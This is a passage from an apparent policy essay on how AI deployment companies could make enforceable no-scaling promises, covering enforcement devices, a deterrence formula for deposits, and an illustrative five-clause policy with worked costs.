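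Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers to banks. Regulators can approve medicines product by product because a medicine does not usually become riskier after it leaves the factory. They supervise the bank itself because a failure in one of its processes can make a safe financial product dangerous overnight. Ball and Ramakrishnan's illustrative rule would cover any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on researching and training general-purpose models. Under this wording, a company that spent $2 billion on its suppliers' models and nothing on developing its own would be exempt.

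They propose laws for the largest developers, but the proposal has two lessons for a voluntary promise. One is that the promise should bind the company's affiliates as well. Otherwise a deployment organisation could set up a sister company to train a model and then buy the model from it. Courts and regulators already deal with similar tricks in banking and labour law by looking at who controls the companies.

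The other lesson is that a company required to disclose each "new model" can argue that a fine-tuned or scaffolded one isn't new. Ball and Ramakrishnan propose that companies report at regular intervals on major new capabilities in anything they train, store or deploy. Companies would also report any decision likely to increase capability substantially, whether they called the result a new model, an update or a system. For a deployment organisation, this is probably more useful than the spending threshold because it covers scaffolding without anyone having to define it.

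The approach leaves out most deployment organisations. If dangerous capabilities spread to many companies behind the frontier, a rule for the few largest spenders will miss them, and Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer to this. Goemans and colleagues add that rules for organisations can become a formality, where a company has the right committees and documents but makes the same decisions as before.

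### Who can enforce the promise

A company can put a no-scaling promise into several kinds of document. The details depend on the country and the wording, but these are the usual arrangements:

| Device | Who can sue | Who can see whether the company complies | Who can waive it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charter clause | Shareholders, sometimes directors | Directors; the public sees only the clause | The board and shareholders, by amending the charter |
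| Covenant with an investor or funder | The investor or funder | The investor or funder, through the accounts | The investor or funder |
| Supplier contract | The supplier, which may also cut off access | The supplier, but only for its own models | The supplier |
| Outside audit | Usually nobody outside the company | The auditor, and the public if the auditor may publish | The company, by not renewing the audit |
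| Published compute records | Usually nobody, unless a false record misled investors or customers | Anyone, as far as the records are complete | The company, by ceasing to publish |

Under the first three devices, those who can sue may profit from not enforcing the commitment. Shareholders gain if training a model is profitable, and a supplier can trade its rights for something it wants more, as OpenAI did when it released Microsoft from a cap on training compute. An audit or a public record lets outsiders see a breach but gives them no power to stop it.

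A stronger arrangement would combine them. The company could sign a contract with a non-profit trustee that has no financial interest in the company, and give the trustee a special share so that it would need the trustee's consent to amend the clause in its charter. The auditor would report to the trustee. The company could also let its cloud providers confirm how many chip hours it had rented, so that it could not leave a training run out of its records. Goemans and colleagues describe serious privacy and legal obstacles to cloud providers monitoring their customers, but disclosing a total with the customer's agreement should face fewer.

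Employees may notice a breach first, and METR's template includes a way for them to report it anonymously. SB 53's whistleblower protections cover only certain safety staff at frontier developers, so a deployment organisation would have to write similar protections into its own contracts.

Better checking also makes a breach cheaper to deter. Suppose breaking the promise would earn a company an amount *G*, and outsiders would discover the breach with probability *d*. If they do, the company hands over its gain and also loses a deposit *P*. Breaking the promise is then unprofitable when

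*dP* > (1 − *d*)*G*

In the earlier example, with a $30 million gain and a one-in-four chance of discovery, the deposit has to exceed $90 million. If audits increase the chance to nine in ten, a deposit of just over $3.3 million is enough. A small company could raise that much, but a lawyer would have to draft the terms carefully, because courts in many countries refuse to enforce contractual penalties they consider disproportionate.

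### An illustrative five-clause policy

The following illustrative draft is for a literature-search company with $40 million in annual revenue. No company has adopted it, and the figures are invented.

1. **Training.** The company and its affiliates will use no more than 10²³ operations a year in total to train or modify models. This includes discarded attempts and artificial data. They will not train on another company's model outputs.
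2. **Systems.** An outside tester will run every major new system, with its scaffolding, on three named tests at a fixed budget. If a system beats the best published result on any of them by more than five points, the company will withhold it for 90 days while the trustee commissions a risk review.
3. **Upgrades.** The company will wait 60 days before it adopts a supplier's stronger model, unless it needs the model to fix a safety problem.
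4. **Customers.** The company will not sell tools for automating AI research to any firm that, with its affiliates, spends more than $1 billion a year on developing AI. Tools that only monitor models are exempt.
5. **Enforcement.** The company will publish its training compute every quarter and pay for a yearly audit. A non-profit trustee will hold a $5 million deposit, may sue, and must approve any exception or amendment. After a breach the company hands over its profit from it and loses the deposit. The policy binds any buyer of the company and ends after five years unless the company renews it.

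Now suppose the company is tempted by four moves:

| Move | Clause that catches it | What the company must do | Cost to the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt a stronger supplier model | 3 | Wait 60 days | $0.8 million, if 2% of a year's revenue goes to faster rivals |
| Post-train an open-weight model with 2 × 10²⁴ operations | 1 | Abandon the plan | $26.6 million over five years |
| Build scaffolding that sets a record by ten points | 2 | Withhold the system for 90 days | $1.5 million in tests and delayed sales |
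| Sell research automation to a frontier developer | 4 | Turn the customer away | $40 million over five years, at $8 million profit a year |

The upgrade clause is the weakest. It only delays the company's adoption of each stronger model by two months, during which other users may find the model's worst faults. A ban on upgrades would slow the growth of the company's capabilities much more, but most of its customers would probably leave within a year or two.

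Clause 1 prohibits the planned post-training run, which is 20 times the annual cap. In one of the Commission's examples, 370,000 hours on Nvidia's H100 chips come to about 6.5 × 10²³ operations. At that rate, the run would take about 1.1 million chip hours and cost roughly $3.4 million, at an assumed $3 per chip hour. If the resulting model saved the company $6 million a year on its suppliers' bills, the company would be $26.6 million better off after five years, after subtracting the training cost. The cap allows about $170,000 of training a year, enough for small fine-tuning jobs.

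If the open-weight model had originally taken 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, the EU threshold would be 10²⁴, and the planned run would also make the company a provider there. A run of 5 × 10²³ operations would break the company's promise but stay below the EU threshold.

Clause 2 may miss the scaffolding, depending on which three tests the company named. A policy that tested only biology and programming would have missed Land's puzzle solver. The standard for comparison also rises with the best published result. If a supplier releases a model that scores as well as the company's system, the company can then release a still better one without a review.

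The clause on selling research automation would cost the company the most and is also the hardest to define. An AI research assistant that can rerun a paper's experiments already automates some AI research. The trustee and the company would have to agree on whether the clause covers a general product, and whether it applies when a frontier developer's staff buy their own subscriptions.

The other four clauses depend on clause 5. If the audit would catch nine in ten breaches, a $5 million deposit deters any breach worth less than $45 million, so it is just large enough to deter the $40 million sale. If the audit would catch only half, the deposit deters only breaches worth less than $5 million, and the company would profit from both the sale and the post-training.

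### The case against binding terms

Strict terms could stop a company from doing research that makes AI safer. Ought used fine-tuning to reduce unsupported claims in Elicit's answers, and a complete ban on post-training would have prevented that. Researchers who study how a model develops an unwanted behavior may need to train one that has it. Clause 2 would also hamper Ought's original plan to outdo a single large model with small, inspectable steps. If that plan had worked extremely well, the clause would have delayed the release of its best evidence.

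The company could exempt safety research, but somebody would have to decide what counts, because almost any improvement in reliability also makes a product more useful. The company could set a separate compute allowance for research models that never enter a product, and publish the results. For other exceptions, it could follow SB 53, which gives large frontier developers 30 days to publish a material change to their safety framework and the reason for it. METR's template is stricter in one respect, because it requires a committee to approve a change at least two weeks before it takes effect.

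Binding terms can also leave a company dependent on a supplier. If it may not train a substitute, it has less bargaining power over prices and less protection if the supplier withdraws, as OpenAI threatened to do to Cursor. It can keep contracts with several suppliers and an open-weight model in reserve, but these help only if the backup models are good enough for its hardest tasks. An emergency exception for the loss of a supplier would reduce the danger, but the trustee would have to make sure that the company had not caused the loss itself, for instance by refusing a reasonable price.

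The technology may make the terms obsolete before they expire. The Center for Data Innovation notes that the Commission can amend the AI Act's compute thresholds itself, while SB 53 requires only an annual reassessment. A private contract needs its own procedure for changing its terms. If the company can change the cap alone, the promise is worth little, but if nobody can change it, the company may spend years obeying a limit no longer related to risk. Giving the trustee a veto over changes avoids both problems, but only if the trustee understands the technology and remains independent of the company that pays it.

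Small companies would feel the cost most. A yearly audit and a $5 million deposit would be a serious burden for a company with $40 million of revenue, and unreasonable for a start-up with ten staff. Such a start-up could begin with the compute cap and a public record, and agree in its charter to add the audit and the deposit once it has raised, say, $50 million. The added terms would then take effect at about the time the company first had enough money to break the promise, and its new investors would know about them before investing.
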